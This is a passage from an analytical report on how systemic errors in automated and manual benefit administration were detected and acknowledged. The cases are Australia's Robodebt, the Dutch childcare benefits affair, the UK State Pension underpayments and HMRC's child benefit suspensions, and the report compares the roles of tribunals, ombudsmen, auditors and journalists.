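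Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. In the other 13 fortnights, the worker has no work, truthfully reports no income and correctly receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. The employer kept the worker on its books all year and reported a total of A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income, the benefit would be A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50. The software therefore calculates the correct total as 13 × A$50 = A$650 and raises a debt of A$5,850. The 10% fee brings the bill to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

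Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it produces errors for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. This was a specification error, much the same as the one Michigan made with quarterly wages. Centrelink had used averaging before, but according to the legal magazine LSJ, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that it had done so "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement.

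### Warnings before the first debt

In December 2014, before the scheme existed, the department's lawyers advised that the law required using the income a person had actually received in each fortnight, and that averaging was inconsistent with it. The government went ahead without changing the law. Because the lawyers had identified the fault before the pilot began in April 2015, the detection lag was effectively zero, and all the later delay was acknowledgement lag.

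People who received a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it, and tribunal members independently reached the same conclusion as the lawyers. The royal commission counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because it was based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. Some of the 431 may have come after the scheme ended, so officials may have ignored somewhat fewer than that while it was running.

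The clearest ruling came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. Before the hearing, he put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to attend. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt. He made four more such rulings that year. In September he learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment, according to The Canberra Times. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

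### Why hundreds of losses did not stop the scheme

Each ruling cancelled or sent back one person's debt. The tribunal's first stage sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so later claimants and tribunal members could not know what Carney had decided. The department knew because it had been a party to every case, but in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about his ruling. Kyrou says the department's duty to conduct litigation fairly required it to disclose the ruling.

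The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second stage, which usually does publish its decisions, but it never did. Its lawyers said the rulings contained no legal error and so gave no ground for a challenge. That was a strange reason to keep the scheme going, because if Carney had made no legal error, averaging was unlawful. In May 2018 an adviser more frankly advised against appealing one ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. By accepting an unpublished ruling, the department lost only one debt, whereas a public defeat could have invalidated all of them.

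Officials also pointed out that tribunal members disagreed with one another, and 114 decisions did favour averaging. But nearly four in five of the decisions counted went against it, and Holmes found that the favourable ones had not considered the parts of the law that might make averaging unlawful. At most, the disagreement was a reason to ask a higher body to settle the question.

The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. The royal commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse decisions, although the law required the secretary to take account of relevant rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

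The appeals also came from a tiny fraction of the people affected. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The 545 tribunal decisions amount to about one for every 730 of those people. Even a department that counted its tribunal losses honestly might have mistaken them for a few unusual cases if its own lawyers had not already explained the cause.

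Carney published his argument in a journal in 2018. The article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to consult an outside law firm. In August 2018, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging in this way. The department neither finalised the advice nor acted on it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they have not.

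The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017, when public criticism led the office to investigate. But officials influenced the wording of the report, and one of them misled the investigators. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading them. The royal commission recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, and that the ombudsman keep a log of contacts with any department under investigation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes Holmes on the "ineffectiveness" of the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs in hindering the scheme.

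### The 2019 case and its aftermath

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, got the question into open court with a Federal Court test case for Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund to a debt calculated from averaged income. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared by consent that her debt was invalid. The same month the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That was about four and a half years after the pilot began and 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

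A class action brought by the law firm Gordon Legal settled in 2020, and the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second claim, which relied on evidence the royal commission had uncovered.

The royal commission had sealed one chapter of its 2023 report so that other bodies could investigate the people named in it. By April 2026 those investigations were over and the government had released the chapter. The anti-corruption commission made findings against two officials, Wilson and Mark Withnell. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission for the scheme. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister, along with three other senior officials. It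 did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because some of their admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant, and the president must tell ministers about systemic problems in its cases. Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 under these rules. He had a reason to be optimistic about the reforms. He concedes that a department could still avoid an authoritative ruling by offering to settle the case.

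### Early diagnosis and late acknowledgement

| Role | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First to notice | Unknown; probably claimants and their lawyers | The department's lawyers, December 2014 |
| First to diagnose | Possibly Judge Wheaton, April 2014 | The department's lawyers, and tribunal members independently from 2016 |
| Forced acknowledgement | Probably the 2015 lawsuit, with press coverage | The 2019 test case |

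Appeals identified the errors in both countries. In Michigan, a judge had named the faulty system within seven months, and in Australia, tribunal members were rejecting averaged debts by the year after the pilot began. Judges and tribunal members were better placed than the agencies' own staff to find the errors because they had to decide whether the evidence proved the debt, not just whether the computer had followed its rules.

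Individual appeals were poor at getting anyone to act. In Michigan, automatic findings ended 465 days after Wheaton's decision, and the agency accepted that thousands of them were false only later, with the 2016 review. In Australia, the delay after Carney's ruling was about twice as long. In both places, the agency finally acted after a public lawsuit challenged the method itself, which the agency could not end by dropping one debt.

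Appeals also depend on judges who are willing to question the rule. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the law for years, so parents lost even when they appealed correctly and on time.

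## Errors taken up by ombudsmen and auditors

Ombudsmen and auditors have more often explained and measured systemic errors that other people had already noticed than found them first, although both can look well beyond one claimant's file and so could recognize such errors early. Dutch parents who lost in court could still complain to the National Ombudsman, who checks whether an agency treated people properly as well as whether it obeyed the law. Auditors check whether public money went where Parliament intended.

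### What sets each of them to work

An ombudsman usually starts from a complaint, and normally expects the person to have complained to the agency first. The agency must then answer the ombudsman's questions and hand over documents. In the Dutch case, the ombudsman asked for the internal instructions on suspected fraud and for reports of visits to childminders. But an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and depends on officials to answer honestly. Officials did not do so in the Robodebt investigation.

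Auditors do not need a complaint to start looking for errors. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2025) covers the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays benefits and pensions. In it, Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, explains that every year he must obtain enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that the department spent its money as Parliament intended. Underpayments and overpayments both count as irregular because they differ from the amount set in legislation.

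The department spent £290.8 billion on benefits and pensions in 2024–25, through too many payments to check individually. Each year its staff examine samples of claims from five or six benefits, and the auditors test some of that work. The department uses the samples to estimate how much it paid incorrectly because of fraud, claimants' mistakes and officials' mistakes. In 2025 the auditors qualified their opinion on the accounts because of fraud and error for the 37th year. Since the auditors issue this warning every year, it gives readers little reason to suspect a new fault.

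Auditors also set aside errors too small to matter to a reader of the accounts. The department overpaid or underpaid the State Pension by an estimated £640 million in 2024–25, and most of this was underpayment. Davies left the State Pension out of his qualification because the errors came to less than 0.5% of the £137.4 billion spent.

Audit offices can also investigate a particular problem. The National Audit Office says in NEN's *Pension underpayment scandal* that it does so when someone raises concerns with it or when its other work suggests that something is wrong. In the first case, somebody outside the audit office has already noticed the problem.

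### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority's benefits department administers it. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020) is the fullest account of how the benefit harmed parents. It is the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath.

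In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their own share. The lawyer recommended a lower benefit and an assessment of each case, but thought the stricter reading could be argued. The department chose the stricter reading and later applied it to administrative slips too, so a missing signature could cost a family a whole year's benefit. As late as 2018, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that a family had no right to any benefit because it had left €190 of its €17,062 childcare bill unpaid.

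The committee found that the law did not explicitly require this rule, although it is often blamed for it, and that nothing in the law's passage through parliament showed legislators wanted it. Parliament did make the system rigid by leaving out a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet had argued that exceptions would disrupt a department that had to run like a machine. Once the courts had accepted the strict reading, officials treated it as the law. The rule was therefore a specification error that was hard to detect, because anyone who checked it against the case law would have found it correct.

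Officials noticed the consequences early. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that recovering the full benefit was a very harsh penalty for parents who had acted out of ignorance. Over the following months, parents wrote to him about demands for amounts from just over €8,000 to more than €30,000, and he replied that he could not act in individual cases. In November 2014, Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, wrote in the margin of a memo that he wondered why parents had to repay everything and not just their own share.

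The tax authority then proposed changing the law, and Wiebes agreed to telephone Asscher if the social affairs ministry objected. The ministry's officials objected in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he never called. Asscher later testified that his officials had not shown him the proposal. The rule remained in force until 2019, when the Council of State softened its position in April and abandoned it in October.

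### What the software did and what officials did

The Dutch affair combined at least two different processes, although people often describe it as an algorithm scandal. In one, a risk model trained on correct and incorrect applications selected suspicious ones for staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's several dozen indicators, which drew on applicants' nationality, made the processing discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

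The other process began with a team of people that the tax authority set up in 2013 to catch dishonest intermediaries such as childminding agencies. The team was known by its Dutch initials, CAF. A Bulgarian gang had recently obtained benefits with fake addresses, and politicians were demanding a harder line. The benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing wrongful awards.

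The CAF team worked from tip-offs, including reports by municipal health inspectors. An employee extracted data about an agency's clients from the computer systems. If the team suspected the agency, the benefits department could stop payments to all its clients before checking any of them. Managers assumed that about 80% of the parents in such groups were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, although they had no figures to support this.

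PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), an investigation commissioned by the finance ministry, cites staff who said that the department processed benefits largely by computer and that employees had to follow a strict decision tree. But the teams that dealt with parents in CAF cases examined every application and its supporting documents by hand. These parents lost their benefits because officials had stopped payments to whole groups and then applied an unforgiving rule, so fixing the risk model would not have helped them.

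### From a lawyer's complaint to the ombudsman's report

In 2014 the department stopped the benefits of 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in a case later known as CAF 11. It confirmed the decision for almost all of them and demanded repayment of benefits going back to 2012. Many families objected, but the department had not told them which documents were missing, and it left some objections unanswered for two years.

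Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, complained to the ombudsman, who referred her to the tax authority's complaints department. She returned in March 2016 and said she was making no progress, but the ombudsman sent her back again. Her complaint concerned the slow handling of seven objections from three clients. The ombudsman opened an investigation into the whole group in November 2016, only after she pointed out that many other people had the same problem. The rule that an agency should first have a chance to resolve a complaint therefore delayed the investigation by about eight months after her second approach. By then the department no longer stopped payments to whole groups, but the families still had their debts.

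The Council of State ruled in favour of one CAF 11 parent on 8 March 2017. It found that the department had stopped her payments carelessly and against the rules on suspension. The ombudsman published his report on 9 August under a title that translates as "No powerplay but fair play". He found that the department had put the parents in an impossible position and recommended that it apologise and compensate them.

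Officials told ministers that the department had changed its methods in 2016 and that the problem could not recur. Wiebes did not want the apology to be "too humble". When Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asked whether the stoppages had caused parents or childcare organizations unnecessary and serious harm, Wiebes replied, "There is no evidence of that." He later told the committee that this answer was idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, apologised only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit, and left them to apply for damages individually.

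Snel and the head of the tax authority, Jaap Uijlenbroek, both regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. The ombudsman had investigated only one agency's clients because the complaint came from there, and officials assumed the problem went no further than his investigation. Uijlenbroek, whose organization held the files of the other CAF investigations, admitted to the committee that he could have asked whether there were other cases.

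### How the affair widened

Parliament and the press kept asking questions. In March 2019 Snel promised that the Central Government Audit Service, the government's internal auditor, would examine the other CAF cases, but the auditors did not begin until September. Meanwhile, questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led the tax authority to re-examine CAF 11 itself. On 4 June a team leader who had reviewed the file reported that the original investigation was fragmentary and incomplete, and had never justified treating the parents as suspects.

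That was almost 22 months after the ombudsman's report. Snel now wanted to compensate the parents, but he waited for an advisory committee, which concluded in November that the department had treated the group with institutional bias. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 parents then counted in CAF 11 had received compensation.

The wider problem affected about a hundred times as many people. In March 2020 Snel's successor reported that the tax authority had labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent from 2012 to 2019. The label barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. A random check later suggested that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Under its compensation scheme, the government has since recognized tens of thousands of parents as victims.

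### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen, a senior legal specialist who had joined the benefits department in 2016, recommended compensation five months before the ombudsman did. Writing two days after the Council of State's ruling, she found that the department had stopped the benefits of about 300 people on the wrong legal ground, with no work instructions and no regard for their legal protection. She concluded that the department had acted reprehensibly and should offer the parents a settlement.

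The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March 2017. It set up a group to negotiate with González Pérez, but the group insisted that each parent first produce evidence, and the talks failed. Palmen left the department in May.

The memo was hard to find because nobody had sent it to the team's secretary for filing. It had no date, author or addressee, and the minutes of the away day mentioned the court ruling but not the memo. PwC established from emails and interviews that repeated searches then missed it.

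| Date | Search or inquiry | Why the memo was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | The tax authority's internal auditors look for CAF 11 documents | They searched the names of files and folders, not their contents |
| June 2019 | Officials prepare fact sheets for Snel | A draft mentioned the memo, but the final set did not |
| November 2019 | The ministry answers a freedom of information request from RTL Nieuws | The request asked for documents sent to political leaders |
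| March 2020 | The Central Government Audit Service reports on other CAF cases | It learned of the memo two days before publication and thought it added nothing new |
| August 2020 | The ministry collects documents for the parliamentary inquiry | An employee held the memo back because it had not reached the top officials |

The June 2019 episode looks the most suspicious. Palmen sent the memo to a colleague after Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. The next day, one employee asked another not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system, saying this was to avoid confusing the reconstruction of who had received it and when. PwC found no clear explanation for why the final fact sheets left the memo out.

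Members of parliament eventually noticed the reference in the draft fact sheet and asked for the memo by name. They received a redacted copy on 20 October 2020, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. The full text followed in December, after the committee had read out the missing passages at a public hearing.

Palmen's memo showed that the department's managers had received a correct diagnosis of the unlawful stoppages, and a remedy, from their own specialist. Several officials told PwC that the memo no longer mattered in 2019, because the court and the ombudsman had made the same criticisms. They were partly right. Palmen had also accepted that the case against the childminding agency was strong, so she had not found the weakness in the evidence that came to light in June 2019. But at least two of the searches were limited to papers that had reached senior officials or ministers.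 Such a search will always miss a warning that stalled lower down, and the organization will seem not to have understood an error that its own staff had explained.

### Britain's State Pension

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions underpaid some pensioners for about 35 years while auditors examined its accounts every year. Caseworkers made these mistakes, so this is not a case of automated adjudication. It is still a useful test of auditing, because the same underpayments would have been just as hard to see in the accounts if software had caused them.

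The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) traces the errors to complicated rules and missed manual reviews. For people who claimed before April 2016, a pension could rise when their spouse reached pension age or died, or when they turned 80. Caseworkers often had to set a reminder by hand to review the pension at the right time. Some forgot, and others left the reminders unprocessed because the department gave priority to new claims. Only a small group of specialists fully understood the rules.

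The former pensions minister Steve Webb told The Independent that pensioners who asked about their payments too often heard that "all was well". Webb had become a partner at the consultancy LCP, according to *134,000 people underpaid £1bn in state pensions, NAO investigation reveals* (Jones, 2021). From January 2020, he and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at the website This is Money, sent the department examples of underpaid pensioners, and in May they published an estimate of the total. In August, the department ran a full scan of its computer system and confirmed a significant problem.

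The earliest underpayment the department had found dated from 1985. The detection lag was therefore about 35 years, while the acknowledgement lag was between three and seven months. In Robodebt, the error was diagnosed before the first debt, but years of resistance followed. Pensions officials had less to defend, since nobody had designed the underpayments as a policy or counted on the savings.

Auditors had missed the errors because of how they and the department checked pensions. The department estimated in 2021 that it owed £1.05 billion to the pensioners it could trace. Spread evenly over 35 years, that is about £30 million a year, a small fraction of a pension budget that had passed £100 billion by 2022–23. About 94,000 of the people affected were still alive, among 12.4 million pensioners, so a random sample of 1,000 pensioners would have contained about eight of them. Those eight would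 have included married people, widows and people over 80, so a reviewer could easily have taken the errors for unrelated mistakes. The department's quality checks were also poorly suited to finding the errors, because from 2009 they concentrated on whether staff had handled recent events correctly, such as a change of address, rather than on whether the whole pension was right.

The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said at a hearing published by the UK Parliament that the National Audit Office would probably not have investigated without Webb and Jefferies. The office worked out why the checks had failed and found that staff correcting the old mistakes were making new ones of the same kinds. The department's estimate of the number of victims rose from 134,000 to 237,000, then fell to 165,000 by 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Report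 on Accounts* (2023).

The same report describes a second error of similar size. From 1978 to 2010, Home Responsibilities Protection was supposed to protect the pensions of people who stayed at home to look after children. Many of their contribution records did not show it, and the department estimated that it had underpaid 210,000 people by £1.3 billion. According to Civil Service World's *Home Responsibilities Protection*, the DWP and HMRC identified this error themselves. But HMRC could not trace everyone, because it had deleted old child benefit records to comply with data protection rules, so the delay made the error harder to correct. *'You could be owed money!'* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the gaps in contribution records were still the largest single cause of State Pension underpayments in June 2026.

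### Australia's automatic cancellations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 report on the Targeted Compliance Framework concerned a much smaller error. Unlawful cancellations averaged little more than one a day over 818 days. An auditor would have been unlikely to notice so few in the accounts, and a check for overpayments would have missed them because the people affected were underpaid.

The Ombudsman instead asked whether an official had considered if cancelling was appropriate, as the amended law required. Ombudsmen are well suited to ask this question because it concerns how an agency reached a decision, not just whether the amount was right.

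The last cancellation the employment department counted was in July 2024, the year before the Ombudsman reported, so the report did not stop the error. Its main contribution was to explain publicly how the fault had persisted despite the agency's own legal checks.

### Whether auditors find anything new

| Role | Dutch CAF 11 stoppages | State Pension | Australian cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
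| First to notice | Parents and their lawyer | Pensioners | Unknown |
| First to diagnose | Palmen for the whole group, March 2017; a court had ruled on one case in 2015 | Probably Webb and Jefferies, by May 2020 | Unknown |
| Forced acknowledgement | Journalists and members of parliament, after the ombudsman's report | Webb and Jefferies | Unknown |

No auditor appears in this table. Michigan's auditors reported after the automatic fraud findings had ended, and the National Audit Office's 2026 report on child benefit followed press coverage of the wrongful suspensions. The well-known cases therefore support the claim that auditors measure errors more often than they discover them. But auditors probably discover more errors than these cases suggest, because a fault that an auditor finds and a department quietly fixes is unlikely to become well known.

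These cases also include counterexamples. The mistakes in the pension correction exercise were new, and the auditors found them within about eight months of its start. The auditors also examined why individual payments were wrong, not just the total, and identified a fault in how the DWP uses its own data. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the error as the claimant's, although its own systems show what it is paying them. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that Davies had objected to this since 2018–19. The department still overpaid an estimated £73 million in 2024–25 by failing to take other benefits into account.

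The errors auditors notice also depend on which losses they look for. Before Michigan automated its fraud findings, its auditors complained that staff accused too few people. Dutch auditors had likewise warned for years that the childcare benefit was open to fraud. Both warnings may have been justified, but they encouraged agencies to pursue overpayments and did nothing to protect people from false accusations.

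An auditor can also lose sight of underpayments when the definition of an error changes. The DWP estimates that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2024–25 by not reporting something that would have raised their benefit. It stopped counting this as error in 2023–24 because people have no legal right to the money until they report the change. Davies accepted the legal argument and removed the sum from his qualification of the accounts, but he still publishes it. When thousands of people fail to report the same change, the cause may well be a confusing form.

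The most promising way for auditors to find more systemic errors is to study the errors already in their samples. In 2021 the National Audit Office recommended that the DWP routinely check whether the underpayments it detected had a systemic cause. Two years later the National Audit Office was still recommending an "early warning system" to do this, and asking the department to encourage frontline staff to report large or unusual underpayments.

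## Errors exposed by journalists

A journalist can take up a complaint at once, whereas the Dutch ombudsman sent González Pérez back to the tax authority. By publishing one person's story, a journalist may also find others with the same problem. But journalists cannot demand files or answers, and depend on claimants, insiders and public records. In Britain's child benefit case, press coverage probably did more to end the error than to discover it. Reporting on two American health insurers uncovered practices that patients could not have seen, though both companies defend what they did.

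### How reporters find a common fault

The first step is usually to compare the accounts of people who do not know each other. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) compared those of two Belfast families. A woman the news site called Maria had flown to Italy from Belfast in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. Mark Toal, a health service worker, had flown home from England to Dublin with his family in August 2022. In October 2025 HMRC wrote to both, saying that they had left the UK and that it had no record of their return. Either letter alone might have been a clerical slip, but both travellers had come home through Dublin and across a land border without passport checks. Dáire Hughes, a member of parliament, was by then representing 14 such families.

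Publication can bring in new cases that test the first explanation of an error. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes parents in England who came forward within days, and whose journeys had nothing to do with Dublin. Michael Boylan's family had flown from London to France and come back by ferry, and Simon Pilbrow had flown both ways through Heathrow. The first article had therefore explained only part of the fault. Maria and Pilbrow had each suggested checking their payroll records, which would show in both cases that they were still working in the UK.

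Records requests take longer and are often more useful for showing what an organization knew than for finding the fault. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* draws on HMRC's figures from a 2024 trial, which flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland as having left the country when only 28 had. The results also depend on how a request is worded, which is why RTL Nieuws missed the Palmen memo in the Netherlands.

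Leaked documents matter most when the people affected cannot see what they have in common. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses a claim does not know how long anyone spent reviewing it or how many other patients got the same answer.

### Errors that journalists tend to miss

HMRC's error was unusually easy to report because each family suddenly lost a regular payment and received a letter accusing them of something they knew to be false. Few systemic errors are so obvious to their victims, and people who gain from an error have little reason to contact a newspaper. Errors that affect only a few people at a time are also hard for reporters to spot. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations happened little more than once a day, so a reporter would have had few people to compare.

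Reporters also look for striking cases. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes one mother who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis and another whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Such cases prove that the records could be badly wrong, but not how often this happened.

### Why holidaymakers looked like emigrants

HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so someone who moves abroad without telling it can go on receiving child benefit for years. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC tried to find these people by giving the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, the names, birth dates and addresses of claimants. The Home Office compared these with its travel data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

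The travel data came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before a flight. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and records of people entering were not available on the systems the Home Office used to share data. A long absence therefore had to be inferred from a departure with no later return on record, and this inference could fail in several ways.

- The departure might never have happened, because the data included people who booked a flight and then cancelled or missed it.
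- The return might have been by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, when the match used only flights.
- The traveller might have flown to Dublin and crossed into Northern Ireland by road or rail.
- The record might have been wrong or belonged to someone else. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, told The Detail that HMRC had accused her of moving to Spain, a country she had never visited.

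The Home Office had advised HMRC to use the data only as a starting point for further enquiries. HMRC's main safeguard was to check its payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This check could not help people who were self-employed or out of work.

### From the pilot to the rollout

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and experienced staff cleared another 527 using payroll records. HMRC then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and immediately suspended their payments. It concluded that 61% of these claimants were ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks, and estimated that the method would save £14 for every £1 it cost.

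The same results meant that 1,411 eligible families had temporarily lost their payments. HMRC had expected to catch some eligible people and assessed the burden on them as a "small additional" amount of administration.

For the full rollout, HMRC planned to use staff experienced in tax credit investigations. When they were delayed, it used temporary staff, although it thought they could not interpret payroll records reliably. In May 2025, a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff had decided to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. It also approved a longer form for travel to most European countries, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of these changes.

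The Home Office's match also changed, without HMRC planning it, to cover five years of travel instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born.

Advice NI, an advice service that HMRC funds, told The Detail that it would have warned of the risk the Dublin problem posed to Northern Irish families if HMRC had told it about the scheme.

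HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But the standard process was to suspend them as soon as an enquiry opened, before the family had replied and without looking at the payroll evidence. This makes it a borderline case of automated adjudication, because a person suspended the payments but apparently did not judge whether the family had really left. It was a specification error, since staff followed the process HMRC had designed.

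### Whether the press discovered the error

HMRC treats the missing payroll check as the cause, so the dates below count from around the start of August 2025, when it began suspending people without that check. If the fault was instead relying on incomplete travel records, it began with the first wrong suspensions in the 2024 pilot, when HMRC already knew that the records had gaps.

The National Audit Office published HMRC's weekly figures, which begin with only a few hundred new enquiries a week.

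| Week beginning, 2025 | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |
| 3 November | 0 | 2,803 | 19 |

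HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rate in the last column is the better warning sign. It rose from 4 to 13 in two weeks, and the auditors date the increase to early October. The warning was less clear at the time, because the rate had already reached 10 in August, when there were few cases. HMRC also watched the total number of complaints about child benefit, which did not rise. With 6.9 million families receiving the benefit, complaints from a few thousand are easy to miss in the total.

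Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC realized in mid-October that removing the payroll check had drawn in people who should not have been included, a detection lag of about two and a half months. HMRC has an interest in showing that it found the problem itself, but other evidence supports the date. BBC News' *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* credits The Detail with the first report and includes HMRC's reply that it had already reinstated payments to 134 people in Northern Ireland after checking their employment. HMRC must have begun those checks before the article appeared.

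The first articles came out on the weekend of 25 and 26 October. The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025), which carries the Guardian's text, is dated 26 October. Reporters had already been asking questions. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that an advice group contacted HMRC in October because journalists were asking about suspensions based on flight records. The exact date of those questions is unknown, so they may have helped HMRC diagnose the problem, but the role of claimants' calls and letters from members of parliament is better documented.

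The evidence that the press hastened the end of the error is stronger. HMRC opened more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October than in any other, although by its own account it already understood the problem. The following week, after the articles appeared, the number fell by 86%, and HMRC no longer suspended payments immediately in about half of the new enquiries. Then it stopped opening enquiries altogether. If it had stopped on 19 October, about 5,600 families would have kept their payments. If they were as likely to be eligible as the rest, about 3,300 of them were entitled to the money.

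HMRC also promised more as the coverage spread. It first told The Detail that it would check payroll records before suspending anyone else's payments, which did not help the thousands whose payments had already stopped. After parents in England came forward, it announced that it would give families a month to reply before any suspension and set up a team for those whose payments it had wrongly suspended, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. It restored the payroll check on 29 October, and by mid-November it had applied the check to the open cases and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments.

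HMRC might have made some of these changes anyway. It had to train the temporary staff to do the payroll check, which could explain part of the delay after mid-October. Members of parliament were also pressing it, so they share the credit with the press for forcing HMRC to acknowledge the errors. The Treasury Committee later called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

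HMRC told Treasury ministers about the problem in late October. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, apologised in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 14 November, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarizes. The acknowledgement lag was about a month at most. But HMRC accepted fault only in its own process. In a mid-November report that The Detail obtained through a freedom of information request, it told the Cabinet Office that the exchange of travel data was working "as expected and agreed". HMRC still expected to find about 64% of the cases ineligible.

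### How many of the families were eligible

The final proportion was much lower than 64%. Marks reported in a letter published by the UK Parliament that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had found about 14,400 of the families eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

Earlier press figures had erred in the other direction. The Detail reported that by the end of December HMRC had found more than 17,000 families eligible and only 1,019 ineligible. Those numbers came from HMRC, which later discovered that it had included cases it never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The early figures were also skewed because HMRC could clear eligible families quickly from payroll records or by telephone, but closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. On the corrected figures,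 8% of closed cases were ineligible in December and 41% in February.

The number of ineligible cases fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered decisions claimants had disputed. Even the July figure may include some eligible families, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond. Pearson at first ignored her letter because she doubted it was genuine.

The National Audit Office compared the rollout with the pilot, using the position in April 2026.

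| Outcome of matches investigated | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still undecided | 0% | 3% |

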